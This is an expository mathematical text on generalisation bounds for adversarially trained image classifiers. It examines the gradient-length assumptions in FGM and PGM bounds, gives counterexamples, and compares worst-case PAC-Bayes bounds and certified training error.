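The attacked loss is one minus the average of this score. Staying put has zero cost, so the score is at most 1 and the attacker never chooses a move whose cost exceeds 1. For moves within that limit, the slope of the cost is at most $L_c$. If the input shifts slightly, the attacker can still aim for the same $x'$ at almost the same cost, so the score changes by at most $L_c$ times the shift, however irregular the classifier is. The score is therefore $L_c$-Lipschitz, and its averages under two distributions differ by at most $L_c$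 times the $\mathcal W_1$ distance between them. The proof applies this bound once to each classifier, which produces the factor 2.

The drawback of this generality is that the rate depends on dimension. For inputs with $k\ge3$ coordinates and a finite third moment, the expected excess risk shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 coordinates, so halving this rate takes $2^{3072}$ times as many images. The constant in front also grows with $k$ and is at least six million for these inputs, although the excess risk cannot exceed 1. Kim and Kwon also give a version for data with bounded support that replaces $k$ with an intrinsic dimension of the distribution. If that dimension were about 20, halving the rate would still take about a million times as many images.

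The dependence on dimension comes from bias rather than random fluctuation. Under a uniqueness condition on the solution, Kim and Kwon prove that the minimal attacked loss on the training set varies around its mean by order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. That mean may lie further from the true value. Blurring the data first with smooth random noise gives the $1/\sqrt n$ rate around the true value for the blurred distribution as well, under further technical conditions.

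The theorem requires a strictly convex cost, which excludes the usual attack, whose cost is zero within a radius $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it. Kim and Kwon use a three-point example to show that this exclusion is necessary for their approach. The three classes sit at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, each with a third of the mass, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, where no classifier can beat guessing, so the minimal risk is 2/3. If the third class shifts left by any amount, the attacker can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the minimal risk drops to 1/3. Two distributions can therefore be arbitrarily close in $\mathcal W_1$ while their minimal risks differ by 1/3.

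The cost $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with a large power $p$ approximates the fixed radius. The attacker's cost never exceeds 1, so the attack stays within $\varepsilon$, where the slope of the cost is at most $p/\varepsilon$. For $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=2.44$, this limit on the slope is 0.8, and the factor in front of $\mathcal W_1$ is 4. As $p$ grows, the attack approaches the fixed-radius attack, but $L_c$ grows in proportion to $p$, so the bound becomes infinite in the limit.

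## When the gradient assumptions fail

The FGM and PGM theorems assume that the loss gradient has norm at least $\kappa$ near the data, and the WRM theorem assumes that $L$, which bounds how fast the gradient changes, is below the penalty $\lambda$. Xiao and colleagues call the first condition strong and hard to verify. Farnia and colleagues support it with one histogram and do not work through cases where either condition fails. The counterexamples below are calculated directly from the definitions in the theorems and are not published results.

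### The histogram of gradient lengths

Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, which scales down any layer whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit, and plotted the length of the loss gradient at the training images. They describe these lengths as "nicely distributed" and take the plot as a sign that the lower bound holds for spectrally normalised networks. Normalisation would plausibly help because limiting the norms also limits the scores. This keeps the network from becoming arbitrarily confident, and confidence is one of the things that shrink the gradient.

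The plot tests much less than the theorem assumes. It covers only the training images, while the theorem's assumption applies to the whole ball around every possible image. The gradient also depends on the label, and the plot uses only one label per image. All networks in the class must share a single $\kappa$, but the plot includes only a few trained networks. Finally, $\kappa$ is a minimum, so a handful of tiny gradients can determine its value, and among 50,000 images they would be invisible in a histogram.

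More data of the same kind would not show that the assumption holds, because the theorem requires that no image have a gradient shorter than $\kappa$. If 50,000 new images were measured and none had a shorter gradient, we could say with 95% confidence only that at most 0.006% of all images do.

Even if the assumption is true for these networks, the bound is not small. For PGM training of AlexNet, Farnia and colleagues used validation runs to choose a limit of 1.6 on each spectral norm. A five-layer network with every norm at 1.6 has $L\approx265$ and a gradient of length at most 10.5. With $\kappa$ at that maximum, the published PGM factor is about $10^{18}$.

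### Confident predictions

Let $\pi$ be the probability that the network gives to the true class. In the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores, the true class has the entry $\pi-1$ and the other entries are positive and sum to $1-\pi$, so the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt2(1-\pi)$. The layers stretch it by at most $p_d$, the product of their spectral norms, which gives

$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2\le\sqrt2\,(1-\pi)\,p_d .$$

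Successful training therefore shrinks $\kappa$. For the example network (five layers of spectral norm 1, with $\varepsilon=2.44$), the upper limit on $\kappa$ at $\pi=0.999$ is 0.0014. Dividing the loss by $\sqrt2$, as the theorem's Lipschitz conditions require, lowers this limit to 0.001. The FGM factor is then at least 12,000 and the square-root term at least 2.5 million.

Because the condition covers the whole ball, it is stricter still. Start at an image and follow the direction of steepest descent along a path of length $\varepsilon$. The path cannot leave the ball, and the loss falls along it at a rate of at least $\kappa$. Since cross-entropy is never negative, every image must satisfy

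$$\kappa\le\frac{\ell(f_w(x),y)}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\pi=0.999$ the loss is 0.001, so $\kappa$ is at most 0.0004, or 0.0003 after dividing by $\sqrt2$. Larger weights do not loosen this bound, because it does not depend on the spectral norms. A single confidently classified image is enough to raise the example network's FGM factor to 42,000.

The same effect turns the margin against the bound. The theorem is informative only if some training images keep a lead of more than $\gamma$ under attack. With $K$ classes, such a lead means that

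$$1-\pi\le\frac{K-1}{K-1+e^\gamma}$$

at the attacked point, which lies inside the ball. A larger margin divides the square-root term by $\gamma$, but it can increase the FGM factor in proportion to $e^\gamma$. For the example network with ten classes, raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 lifts the smallest possible factor from 17 to about 30,000. The square-root term can then be no smaller than 180 times its former minimum, although the margin is ten times as large.

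This problem comes from the choice of loss, however, and a change to the theorem removes it. Let $g=\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$ be the log-odds against the true class. The cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^g)$, so

$$\nabla_x\ell=(1-\pi)\,\nabla_xg .$$

The gradients of $g$ and $\ell$ point in the same direction. FGM and PGM discard the gradient's length, so they produce the same perturbation for both, and the theorems use the loss only to define the attack. The gradient of $g$ with respect to the scores has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$ however confident the network is, and $g/\sqrt2$ meets both Lipschitz conditions. The theorems can therefore be stated with $g$ in place of $\ell$, and confident predictions then no longer force $\kappa$ towards zero. $\kappa$ can still approach zero if the scores stop responding to the input.

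### Classes enclosed by other classes

Take a single input coordinate, and let class A occupy the middle of an interval with class B on both sides. A network might give A a lead of $m(x)=1-x^2$. The loss for label A is then $\log(1+e^{x^2-1})$, with gradient

$$\frac{2x}{1+e^{1-x^2}},$$

which is zero at $x=0$. FGM moves an image at 0.01 to the right by the full $\varepsilon$ and an image at −0.01 to the left by the same amount. Weight noise that shifts the minimum by 0.02 reverses the attack on every image in between. The log-odds do not help, because their gradient is zero at the same point.

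No smooth network avoids this. To separate A from B on both sides, the loss for label A must be lower in the middle than at the two class boundaries, so it has a minimum between them. More generally, $\kappa=0$ if a bounded region within $\varepsilon$ of the data contains a point where the loss for some label is either lower or higher than everywhere on the region's edge. The loss then has a minimum or a maximum inside the region.

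For the ball around a single image, this means that at least one perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ must not raise the loss, so no image can be the clearest example of its class within its own ball. This restriction is severe in one dimension but may be mild for images with 3,072 coordinates, where some small change can usually make the network more confident. One could look for violations by using PGM to minimise the loss from each image and checking whether it stops inside the ball.

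Some networks do satisfy the condition by construction. Suppose that no layer is wider than the one before it, that every weight matrix has full rank, and that the activation's slope is always positive, as with tanh or ELU. In the chain-rule formula $\nabla_x\ell=W_1^\top D_1\cdots D_{d-1}W_d^\top q$, where $q$ is the gradient with respect to the scores, every factor then turns a non-zero vector into a non-zero vector. The gradient cannot vanish. If $s_i$ is the smallest singular value of layer $i$ and $c$ is the smallest slope that the inputs can produce,

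$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2\ge c^{\,d-1}\,\|q\|_2\prod_{i=1}^ds_i .$$

The example network has a suitable shape, with 3,072 inputs and 100 units in each layer. But if the smallest singular value in each layer were 0.1, the largest $\kappa$ the inequality could guarantee would be $10^{-5}$, and the FGM factor would exceed a million. Networks of this shape also cannot enclose one class in another. In the interval example, a network needs a layer wider than its one-dimensional input. Convolutional networks usually widen in their first layers, so the argument does not cover them.

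### ReLU networks

If every unit in some ReLU layer receives a negative number, the scores do not depend on the input, and the gradient is zero over a whole region instead of at isolated points. If such a region comes within $\varepsilon$ of the data, the gradient assumption fails for every positive $\kappa$.

Kinks in the activations cause a different failure, in which the attack is unstable even though the gradient satisfies the lower bound. Two ReLU units can compute $|x|$, so a network can give class A a lead of $m(x)=1-|x|$. For $|x|\le1$, the gradient of the loss has length at least $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$ wherever it exists. But it changes sign at zero, so FGM again moves images at 0.001 and −0.001 in opposite directions. The normalisation lemma still applies, but the proof fails at the step before it, which requires activations whose slopes change gradually.

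A smooth approximation to ReLU restores the proof at a price. The function

$$\phi_b(t)=\frac1b\log\frac{1+e^{bt}}2$$

stays within $\ln2/b$ of ReLU, and its slope has Lipschitz constant $b/4$. To stay within 0.01 it needs $b=69$, which gives a constant of about 17 instead of the 1 that the theorem assumes. For the example network, $L$ rises from 5 to 70, and the smallest possible FGM factor from 13 to 173. The network's predictions would hardly change. The increase comes from the way the proof measures smoothness, and it becomes infinite as the approximation approaches ReLU itself.

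### Attacks that use the gradient's signs

A theorem of the same kind for FGSM would need a lower bound on the magnitude of every gradient entry, and for images that bound would be extremely small. In a gradient of length 1 with 3,072 entries, the smallest magnitude is at most 0.018. If the entries look like draws from a normal distribution, the smallest is typically about $7\times10^{-6}$, and the minimum over thousands of images is smaller still.

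Here too, the worst case is much worse than the typical one. When one entry crosses zero, the FGSM perturbation changes by $2\varepsilon$, which is small compared with its total length of $55\varepsilon$. If weight noise turns a gradient with normally distributed entries by a small angle $\theta$, in radians, the share of signs that flip is about $\theta/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the usual constant. An angle of 0.001 flips about one sign in 3,072, which changes the perturbation by around 4% of its length. For FGM, the same angle changes it by 0.1%. The change in the FGSM perturbation grows with the square root of the angle instead of in proportion to it, but on average it still goes to zero as the angle does. A lower bound on the smallest entry does not account for this average behaviour. A later section covers a stability result for sign attacks that uses a different approach.

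### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

For a small radius, the loss near an image is close to linear, and the worst perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ raises it by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)\approx\ell(f_w(x),y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2 .$$

The error in this approximation is at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so it is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient's length. The assumption about $\kappa$ requires this same length to stay large.

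Bietti, Mialon and Mairal (2018), in *On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, generalise this connection by treating a network as an element of a function space whose norm measures the function's complexity. Nobody can compute this norm for a deep network, so they approximate it from above and below. Some of the approximations lead to new penalties, and others lead to existing methods: penalties or constraints on spectral norms, gradient penalties and adversarial training. On this view, the normalisation that Farnia and colleagues recommend and the training that they analyse both limit this norm, and neither encourages the network to keep large gradients.

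A linear classifier shows how the penalty acts on $\kappa$. Let all the data lie on the correct side of the boundary at distance $a$ from it, and let $v$ be the gradient of the lead. The lead is $a\|v\|$, and the loss gradient has length

$$\frac{\|v\|}{1+e^{a\|v\|}} .$$

If $a>\varepsilon$, every image is still classified correctly under attack, and training keeps reducing the attacked loss by increasing $\|v\|$. The gradient goes to zero because the exponential decay outweighs the growth in $\|v\|$. If $a<\varepsilon$, the attack causes every image to be misclassified, and the attacked loss is lowest at $\|v\|=0$, where the gradient is also zero. At any value of $\|v\|$ in between, the gradient's length is at most $0.28/a$. For images at twice the CIFAR-10 attack radius from the boundary, that is 0.06.

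The two cases differ when the theorem uses log-odds, because the gradient of the log-odds has length $\|v\|$, which grows in the first case and vanishes in the second. So the penalty permanently worsens $\kappa$ only for images on which the network cannot withstand the attack. Real training sets contain both kinds of image, so the shared weight vector is a compromise between them.

The shorter gradients that Sinha and colleagues found after WRM training fit this description. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, summarise earlier work on whether smaller gradients make a network more robust. They report that penalising input gradients directly can improve robustness, but that more recent results from Kim and colleagues show that a lower gradient norm does not always go with better robustness. Neither finding establishes a minimum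 gradient norm for trained networks, because both concern the typical length of gradients.

The FGM factor depends on the ratio $\varepsilon L/\kappa$, so a smaller gradient would not weaken the bound if the gradient also changed more slowly. Adversarially trained networks tend to be closer to linear around the data than ordinarily trained ones, but the bound does not reflect this because its $L$ is computed from the spectral norms, not from the loss near the images.

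### Gradient masking and one-step training

A network masks its gradients when they fail to lead an attack to harmful perturbations that exist. The FGM theorem can hold for such a network and still say almost nothing about its robustness. Suppose that, along the attack direction, every image's true class has a lead of

$$m(t)=1-8t(1-t)$$

after a move of distance $t$, and that $\varepsilon=1$. At the image itself the loss gradient has length 2.15. FGM takes one step to $t=1$, where the lead is 1 again, so it never causes an error on training images or new ones. But at $t=0.5$ the lead is −1. Fifteen steps of PGM, each of size $2/15$, end at $t=0.4$ and misclassify every image.

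In this example, the attack-specific gap is zero and the worst-case error is 100%. The assumption as Farnia and colleagues state it excludes the example, because the gradient vanishes at $t=0.5$, inside the ball. But their FGM proof needs the lower bound on the gradient only at the original image, where it holds by a wide margin. With more than one coordinate, the gradient can also change direction as the input moves without its norm becoming small, so even the full assumption does not rule out masking.

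Training on a one-step attack such as FGM can produce a network whose accuracy stays high under that attack but falls to nearly zero under PGM, sometimes within a short stretch of training. A small generalisation gap under FGM is then a sign that the network has learned to defeat FGM.

### A condition that the training images can check

In the counterexamples on the line, very few images violate the assumption. In the enclosed-class example, only images near $x=0$ have short gradients. A bound on an average error should be able to tolerate a few exceptions. Farnia and colleagues don't prove a bound that allows them, but for FGM their argument needs only small changes to do so.

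Let $\hat S(t)$ be the share of training images at which the trained network's gradient, for the image's own label, is shorter than $t$. Without the assumption about $\kappa$, the old proof still limits the change in the scores at every image where this gradient has length at least $\kappa$, because the normalisation lemma requires only the longer of two gradients to reach $\kappa$. At worst, the remaining images all count as errors, so their share enters the bound once for the training set and once for new data.

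The share among new images is unknown, but a second use of the PAC-Bayes inequality bounds it. The noise in the proof is so small that it moves the example network's gradient by at most about $\kappa/20$. If a gradient is shorter than $\kappa$ in the trained network, it is shorter than $1.5\kappa$ in the noisy copy. Applied to the indicator of a gradient shorter than $1.5\kappa$, the PAC-Bayes inequality carries this share from new data to the training set. On the training set, such a gradient is shorter than $2\kappa$ in the trained network. Altogether,

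$$L_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)+\hat S(\kappa)+\hat S(2\kappa)+\mathcal O(\text{the previous square-root term}).$$

If $\gamma$ is very large compared with $\varepsilon p_d$, the proof must use somewhat less noise. Using a grid of values for $\kappa$ makes it possible to choose $\kappa$ for each network after training, but adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

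In the interval example, let the images of class A be spread evenly over $[-1,1]$. Near zero the gradient has length $0.54|x|$, so at $\kappa=0.001$ the two shares add about 0.6 percentage points. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces this amount but increases the FGM factor. In $k$ dimensions, if the gradient vanishes only at isolated points, the share of images with a gradient shorter than $\kappa$ typically falls like $\kappa^k$. Because images have many dimensions, isolated minima would then add almost nothing, but flat regions that contain many images would still add a lot.

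The histogram shows only training images, with one label each, for one trained network at a time. Those limits weakened it as evidence for the original theorem, but they don't matter for this version, where its left tail is exactly $\hat S$. For PGM, one would have to count the images with at least one short gradient along the attack's path, and the proof would need less noise because the two networks' paths separate. None of this reduces the square-root term.

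### Whether L stays below λ

The WRM theorem works well for the enclosed class. For the lead $m(x)=1-x^2$, the gradient of the loss has a true Lipschitz constant of about 3.1. With $\lambda=4$, WRM moves an image at 0.01 to the right by 0.0016 and an image at −0.01 to the left by the same distance. FGM also moves the two images in opposite directions, but the WRM perturbations are too short for this to matter.

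The difficulty is the size of the penalty in practice. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Farnia and colleagues set it to 0.002 times the average length of an input, which is about 0.098. A network of five layers with equal spectral norms $b$ has

$$L=b^5\,(b+b^2+b^3+b^4+b^5),$$

and this is below 0.098 only if $b$ is below about 0.59. With $b=1.6$, the limit that validation chose for PGM, $L$ would exceed $\lambda$ by a factor of about 2,700.

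The exact threshold depends on whether the code includes the factor ½ in front of the squared distance in the penalty. Sinha and colleagues, whose settings Farnia and colleagues followed, typically leave it out. If the experiments also left it out, the equivalent $\lambda$ is 0.195 and the threshold for $b$ is 0.65. The conclusion is the same under either convention.

Norms of 0.59 would seriously restrict the network. It would shrink every distance by a factor of at least 14. For an input of average CIFAR-10 length and ten classes, it could give no class a probability above about 82%, even if the image lay in the most favourable direction. Farnia and colleagues report 100% training accuracy under attack for AlexNet with WRM training and no normalisation. This is consistent with the limit, since accuracy ignores confidence, but training with cross-entropy would constantly push the network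 towards more confidence than the limit allows.

The actual Lipschitz constant could still be below $\lambda$ even if $L$ is far above $\lambda$. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking this approximately by computing the Hessian of the loss at each training image and seeing whether the penalty outweighs the curvature. This check covers only the training images, not the points the attack visits as it perturbs them.

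There is also a simple test for violations. Because the loss is never negative, its gradient has length at most $\sqrt{2C\ell}$, or else a short step downhill would take the loss below zero. Combining this with the limit on curvature gives

$$\sqrt{\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)}\le\sqrt{\ell(f_w(x),y)}+\|\delta\|_2\sqrt{C/2} .$$

To make the model misclassify an image, an attack has to raise the image's loss to at least $\ln2$, whose square root is 0.83. With $C=0.098$ and $\|\delta\|_2=2.44$, the last term is 0.54, so every image whose true class the model gives a probability above 92% would be safe from every attack of that size. With $C=0.195$, the threshold is 99.5%. A single exception proves that the gradient changes too fast for the penalty.

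Ordinarily trained networks fail this test easily, because small perturbations change their most confident predictions. WRM-trained networks would have to be tested. If they also fail, WRM is only a heuristic for them. The published theorem uses $L$ rather than the true constant $C$, so it does not cover a network with $L$ above $\lambda$, even if $C$ is small enough. One can replace $L$ with $C$ in the stability lemma, because Farnia and colleagues' own version of the lemma uses $C$. They need the norm-based bound $L$ later, when they fix the noise level before seeing the data, because a grid over spectral norms determines $L$ but not $C$.

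## Bounding the worst-case error without a gradient lower bound

The FGM and PGM theorems need $\kappa$ because weight noise can send the attack to a different point in the ball. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the smallest margin anywhere in the ball instead of the outputs at the attacked points. Weight noise changes that smallest margin only as much as it changes the network's outputs at a fixed input, which the layer-by-layer inequality already limits. Their bound needs neither $\kappa$ nor a smooth activation, and it covers every attack that stays inside the ball. However, its training term is the worst-case error on the training set, which attacks can only underestimate.

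### The key lemma

Let $g$ and $h$ be two continuous functions on the ball. Let $a$ be a point where $g$ is smallest and $b$ a point where $h$ is smallest. Then

$$|g(a)-h(b)|\le\max\big\{|g(a)-h(a)|,\ |g(b)-h(b)|\big\}.$$

In words, the two minima differ by no more than the two functions differ at one of the minimisers. To prove it, note that $g(a)\le g(b)$ because $a$ minimises $g$, so

$$g(a)-h(b)\le g(b)-h(b).$$

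Similarly, $h(b)\le h(a)$ because $b$ minimises $h$, so

$$h(b)-g(a)\le h(a)-g(a).$$

One of the two left-hand sides equals $|g(a)-h(b)|$, which completes the proof.

The lemma's bound does not involve the distance between $a$ and $b$. For example, suppose that $\varepsilon=0.5$ and that, after a move of $t$ along a line, the true class leads by $g(t)=1-t^2+0.01t$ in the trained network and by $h(t)=1-t^2-0.02t$ in a noisy copy. The smallest lead is 0.745 in the trained network, at $t=-0.5$, and 0.740 in the noisy copy, at $t=0.5$. The minimisers are at opposite ends of the interval, but the minima differ by only 0.005, which is below the lemma's bound of 0.015.

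The lead that FGM finds can change much more than the smallest lead does. Let the lead be $1-t^2+t^3+0.01t$ in the trained network and $1-t^2+t^3-0.01t$ in the noisy copy. The slope at $t=0$ makes FGM move to $-0.5$ in the trained network, where the lead is 0.62, and to $0.5$ in the noisy copy, where it is 0.87. The two functions differ by at most 0.01, and the smallest lead changes only from 0.62 to 0.63.

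The proof also shows why the lemma does not apply to FGM. The step $g(a)\le g(b)$ requires $b$ to be one of the points available to an attack on the first network. FGM evaluates a single attacked point per network, and that point depends on the weights. The lemma applies when the attacker chooses the best perturbation from a set that is the same for every network.

### From the lemma to the theorem

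Let $R_\gamma(f_w)$ be the worst-case margin loss, the share of inputs for which the true class's lead is at most $\gamma$ somewhere in the ball. At $\gamma=0$ this is the worst-case error. Xiao and colleagues also write it as the margin loss at the perturbation that maximises the training loss, but with three or more classes that quantity can be smaller. Their proof uses the definition above.

The proof compares classes in pairs. For classes $i$ and $j$, let

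$$RM_{ij}(f_w,x)=\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big[f_w(x+\delta)_i-f_w(x+\delta)_j\big]$$

be the smallest lead of $i$ over $j$ in the ball. By the key lemma, weight noise changes this minimum by no more than it changes the lead at one of the two minimisers. There, both networks receive the same input, of length at most $B+\varepsilon$. The layer-by-layer inequality limits the change in each score, and a difference between two scores changes by at most twice as much. (A factor of $\sqrt2$ would be enough.) With $p_d$ for the product of the spectral norms,

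$$\big|RM_{ij}(f_{w+u},x)-RM_{ij}(f_w,x)\big|\le2e(B+\varepsilon)\,p_d\sum_{l=1}^d\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}.$$

This inequality does not have the second term from the FGM proof, which accounted for the movement of the attack and contained $L$ and $\kappa$.

The true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class is the smallest of its pairwise leads. The minimum of this lead over the ball is therefore the smallest of the pairwise minima, so the same limit applies to it.

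Next, the PAC-Bayes lemma has to work with these minima. Suppose that with probability at least 1/2 the noise changes every $RM_{ij}$ by less than $\gamma/2$, for every possible input. Xiao and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the training set,

$$R_0(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{KL(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\eta}}{n-1}}.$$

The proof is the same as the attack-free one, except that it uses the smallest lead in the ball instead of the lead at the input. The PAC-Bayes inequality still applies because this smallest lead depends only on the network and the example.

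The rest is unchanged. The attack-free proof allowed each score to move by $\gamma/4$, which lets a difference between scores move by $\gamma/2$, so the permitted noise is the same except for $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network also leaves every $RM_{ij}$ the same. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every ReLU network satisfies

$$R_0(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(f_w)+\ln\frac{dn}{\eta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

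For the example network, with $B=48.8$ and $\varepsilon=2.44$, the attack raises the square-root term by 5%, from 192 to 202. The FGM term was 2,700 even with the most favourable $\kappa$.

The theorem does not depend on the training loss or training method, so it also covers networks trained in the standard way. It has a version for smooth activations too, because the key lemma does not depend on the activation. That version needs the balance factor $M$ and the grid over all the layers' norms that Farnia and colleagues use, but these change only the logarithmic term.

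Xiao and colleagues suggest that the generalisation gap is larger under attack because adversarially trained networks have larger spectral complexity relative to their margins. Their reason is that, for fixed weights, the bounds for clean and attacked data are nearly identical. This hypothesis is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it, because two gaps can have the same upper bound and still differ greatly for other reasons.

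### Other perturbation sets

The theorem extends to $\ell_p$ attacks if $B$ bounds the inputs' $\ell_p$ norm and $B+\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $\max\{1,k^{1/2-1/p}\}$, where $k$ is the number of input coordinates. This factor converts the $\ell_p$ bound into a Euclidean one. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the product is 57.2, compared with 55.4 for clean images. The published FGM and PGM theorems do not cover these attacks.

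More generally, the attacker may choose from any set $C(x)$ of altered inputs, such as rotated or recoloured versions of an image. The bound then replaces $B+\varepsilon$ with $D$, the greatest length of any input in these sets. Xiao and colleagues define $D$ over the training images, but their proof requires it to cover the sets for all possible inputs. A quarter turn rearranges an image's pixels without changing its length, so if the attacker can use only quarter turns, $D=B$ and the attack does not increase the complexity term.

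The complexity term depends little on the attack. An image with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 has length at most 55.4, so if the attacker has to produce valid images, $D$ is at most 55.4 whether the attack alters one pixel or replaces the whole picture. The strength of the attack then affects the bound almost entirely through the training term. If the attacker can replace the whole picture, the worst-case training error is 100% and the bound is useless, however small the complexity term is.

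### Residual and graph networks

A residual network (ResNet) adds each layer's input to its output. Xiao and colleagues treat a simple version in which layer $i$ computes $W_i\phi(z)+z$ from the previous layer's output $z$. Such a layer can stretch a distance by at most $\|W_i\|_2+1$, so the spectral complexity becomes

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}=\prod_{i=1}^d\big(\|W_i\|_2+1\big)^2\ \sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(\|W_i\|_2+1)^2}.$$

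With the example network's norms, $\Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}$ is 12,800 instead of 50, which makes the square-root term 16 times as large. Real residual networks are more complicated, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge.

Their proof for this case has a gap. After deriving the new layer-by-layer inequality, it reuses the earlier argument, which begins by rescaling the layers to equal spectral norms. But doubling one weight matrix and halving another changes a residual network's output, because the added input $z$ does not scale with the weights. Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, describe the same obstacle in message-passing networks, which classify a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

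One repair for the residual network is to give each layer noise proportional to $\|W_i\|_2+1$ and use a grid over all $d$ norms. The balance factor $M$ is unnecessary because each $\|W_i\|_2+1$ is at least 1 and the bound is trivial once their product is very large, which already limits the range of the relevant norms. The repair leaves $\Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}$ unchanged and makes the logarithmic term roughly $d$ times as large, which has little effect on the bound.

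*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (Sun and Lin, 2024) extended the worst-case bound to message-passing and graph convolutional networks. Its bounds depend on the spectral norms of the weights and of the matrix that spreads information across the graph. Liang and colleagues let the attacker move each node's features a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ and rewire the graph in any way. They can allow this because the network normalises the matrix of connections, so its spectral norm is at most 1 for every graph. They also adapt the sensitivity-based noise of Yi and colleagues, which replaces a factor that depends on layer width with the number of classes.

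*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* extends the PAC-Bayes approach to unequal performance across classes by bounding the robust error on the class where a ReLU network performs worst.

### Whether the new bound is strictly better

Xiao and colleagues describe their bound as strictly smaller than the earlier ones, which is true of the complexity term. The FGM theorem multiplies $\Phi$ by $(1+\varepsilon L/\kappa)^2$, which is always greater than 1, and the other quantities under the root are equal for the same smooth network.

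The complete bounds also contain training errors, and these differ. FGM's perturbation is one of those in the ball, so its error cannot exceed the worst-case error on either the training set or new data. Write $T$ for the new square-root term and $T^{\mathrm{fgm}}$ for the old one. Two limits on the FGM test error then hold:

$$L_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)+T^{\mathrm{fgm}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)\le R_0(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+T.$$

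The second limit is lower only if

$$\hat R_\gamma(f_w)-\hat L_\gamma^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f_w)<T^{\mathrm{fgm}}-T .$$

This always holds for the example network, because the left-hand side is at most 1 and the right-hand side is about 2,500, but neither limit is informative. With enough data to bring $T^{\mathrm{fgm}}$ down to 0.13 with $\kappa=1$, $T$ would be about 0.01, and the new limit would be lower only if the worst-case margin loss on the training set exceeded the FGM margin loss by less than 12 percentage points. The difference can be far larger for a network that has learned to defeat one-step attacks.

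Xiao and colleagues also argue that their bound is tighter even though it limits a larger gap, since the worst-case gap exceeds the FGM gap in practice. However, the FGM gap can be the larger of the two. Suppose every image has a harmful perturbation in its ball, and FGM misses it on the training images but finds it on new ones. The worst-case error is then 100% on both sets, so the worst-case gap is zero, while the FGM gap is 100 points. A small worst-case gap therefore does not guarantee a small FGM gap.

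For the same reason, the theorem does not show whether $\kappa$ matters. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra factors in earlier bounds "solely" to "mathematical considerations", but they have shown only that a bound on the worst-case gap does not need those factors. The key lemma does not show whether a norm-based bound on the FGM gap needs them. They acknowledge that they have not fully solved the original problem of limiting how far the outputs at the attacked points can move.

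The two bounds also differ in what a developer can compute. Computing the FGM training term requires only one gradient per image and a count. The worst-case training term requires the smallest lead in each ball, and Farnia and colleagues note that finding true adversarial examples is NP-hard. An attack such as AutoAttack gives only a lower bound on this term. If AutoAttack finds errors on 40% of the training images and the true figure is 45%, using 40% makes the calculated upper limit five points too low.

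| | FGM bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered on new data | Euclidean FGM | Every perturbation in the ball |
| Training term | Computable by running FGM | Attacks give only a lower estimate |
| Gradient length | At least $\kappa$ near all data | No condition |
| Activation | Smooth | ReLU or smooth |
| Factor multiplying $\Phi$ | $(1+\varepsilon L/\kappa)^2$ | 1 |
| Square-root term, example network | At least 2,700 | 202 |

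### Using certified training error

An upper estimate of the worst-case training error would make the new bound computable. A certificate provides one. It is a number $c(x)$ that provably does not exceed the true class's smallest lead in the ball around $x$. Let $\hat R^{\mathrm{cert}}_\gamma$ be the share of training images with $c(x)\le\gamma$. This count includes every image whose smallest lead really is at most $\gamma$, and perhaps some others, so

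$$R_0(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+T\le\hat R^{\mathrm{cert}}_\gamma(f_w)+T .$$

If the certificate is a mathematical proof, this step adds no further probability of failure.

The simplest certificate uses the spectral norms. A move of length $\varepsilon$ changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon p_d$, so the lead after the move is at least the clean lead minus this amount. For the example network the amount is 3.45, so at $\gamma=1$ every training image with a clean lead above 4.45 passes. With five spectral norms of 1.6, the limit that Farnia and colleagues chose for PGM training, the amount is 36. Other methods give tighter certificates by following the range of possible values through each layer. They still tend to certify few images unless the developer trained the network for certification, so $\hat R^{\mathrm{cert}}_\gamma$ can be close to 1 even for a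 network that resists every known attack.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) connects certificates and generalisation more directly by deriving a margin-based bound that links test performance, the certified radius and the weights. The bound applies to a smoothed classifier that decides by majority vote, so it does not certify an individual network.

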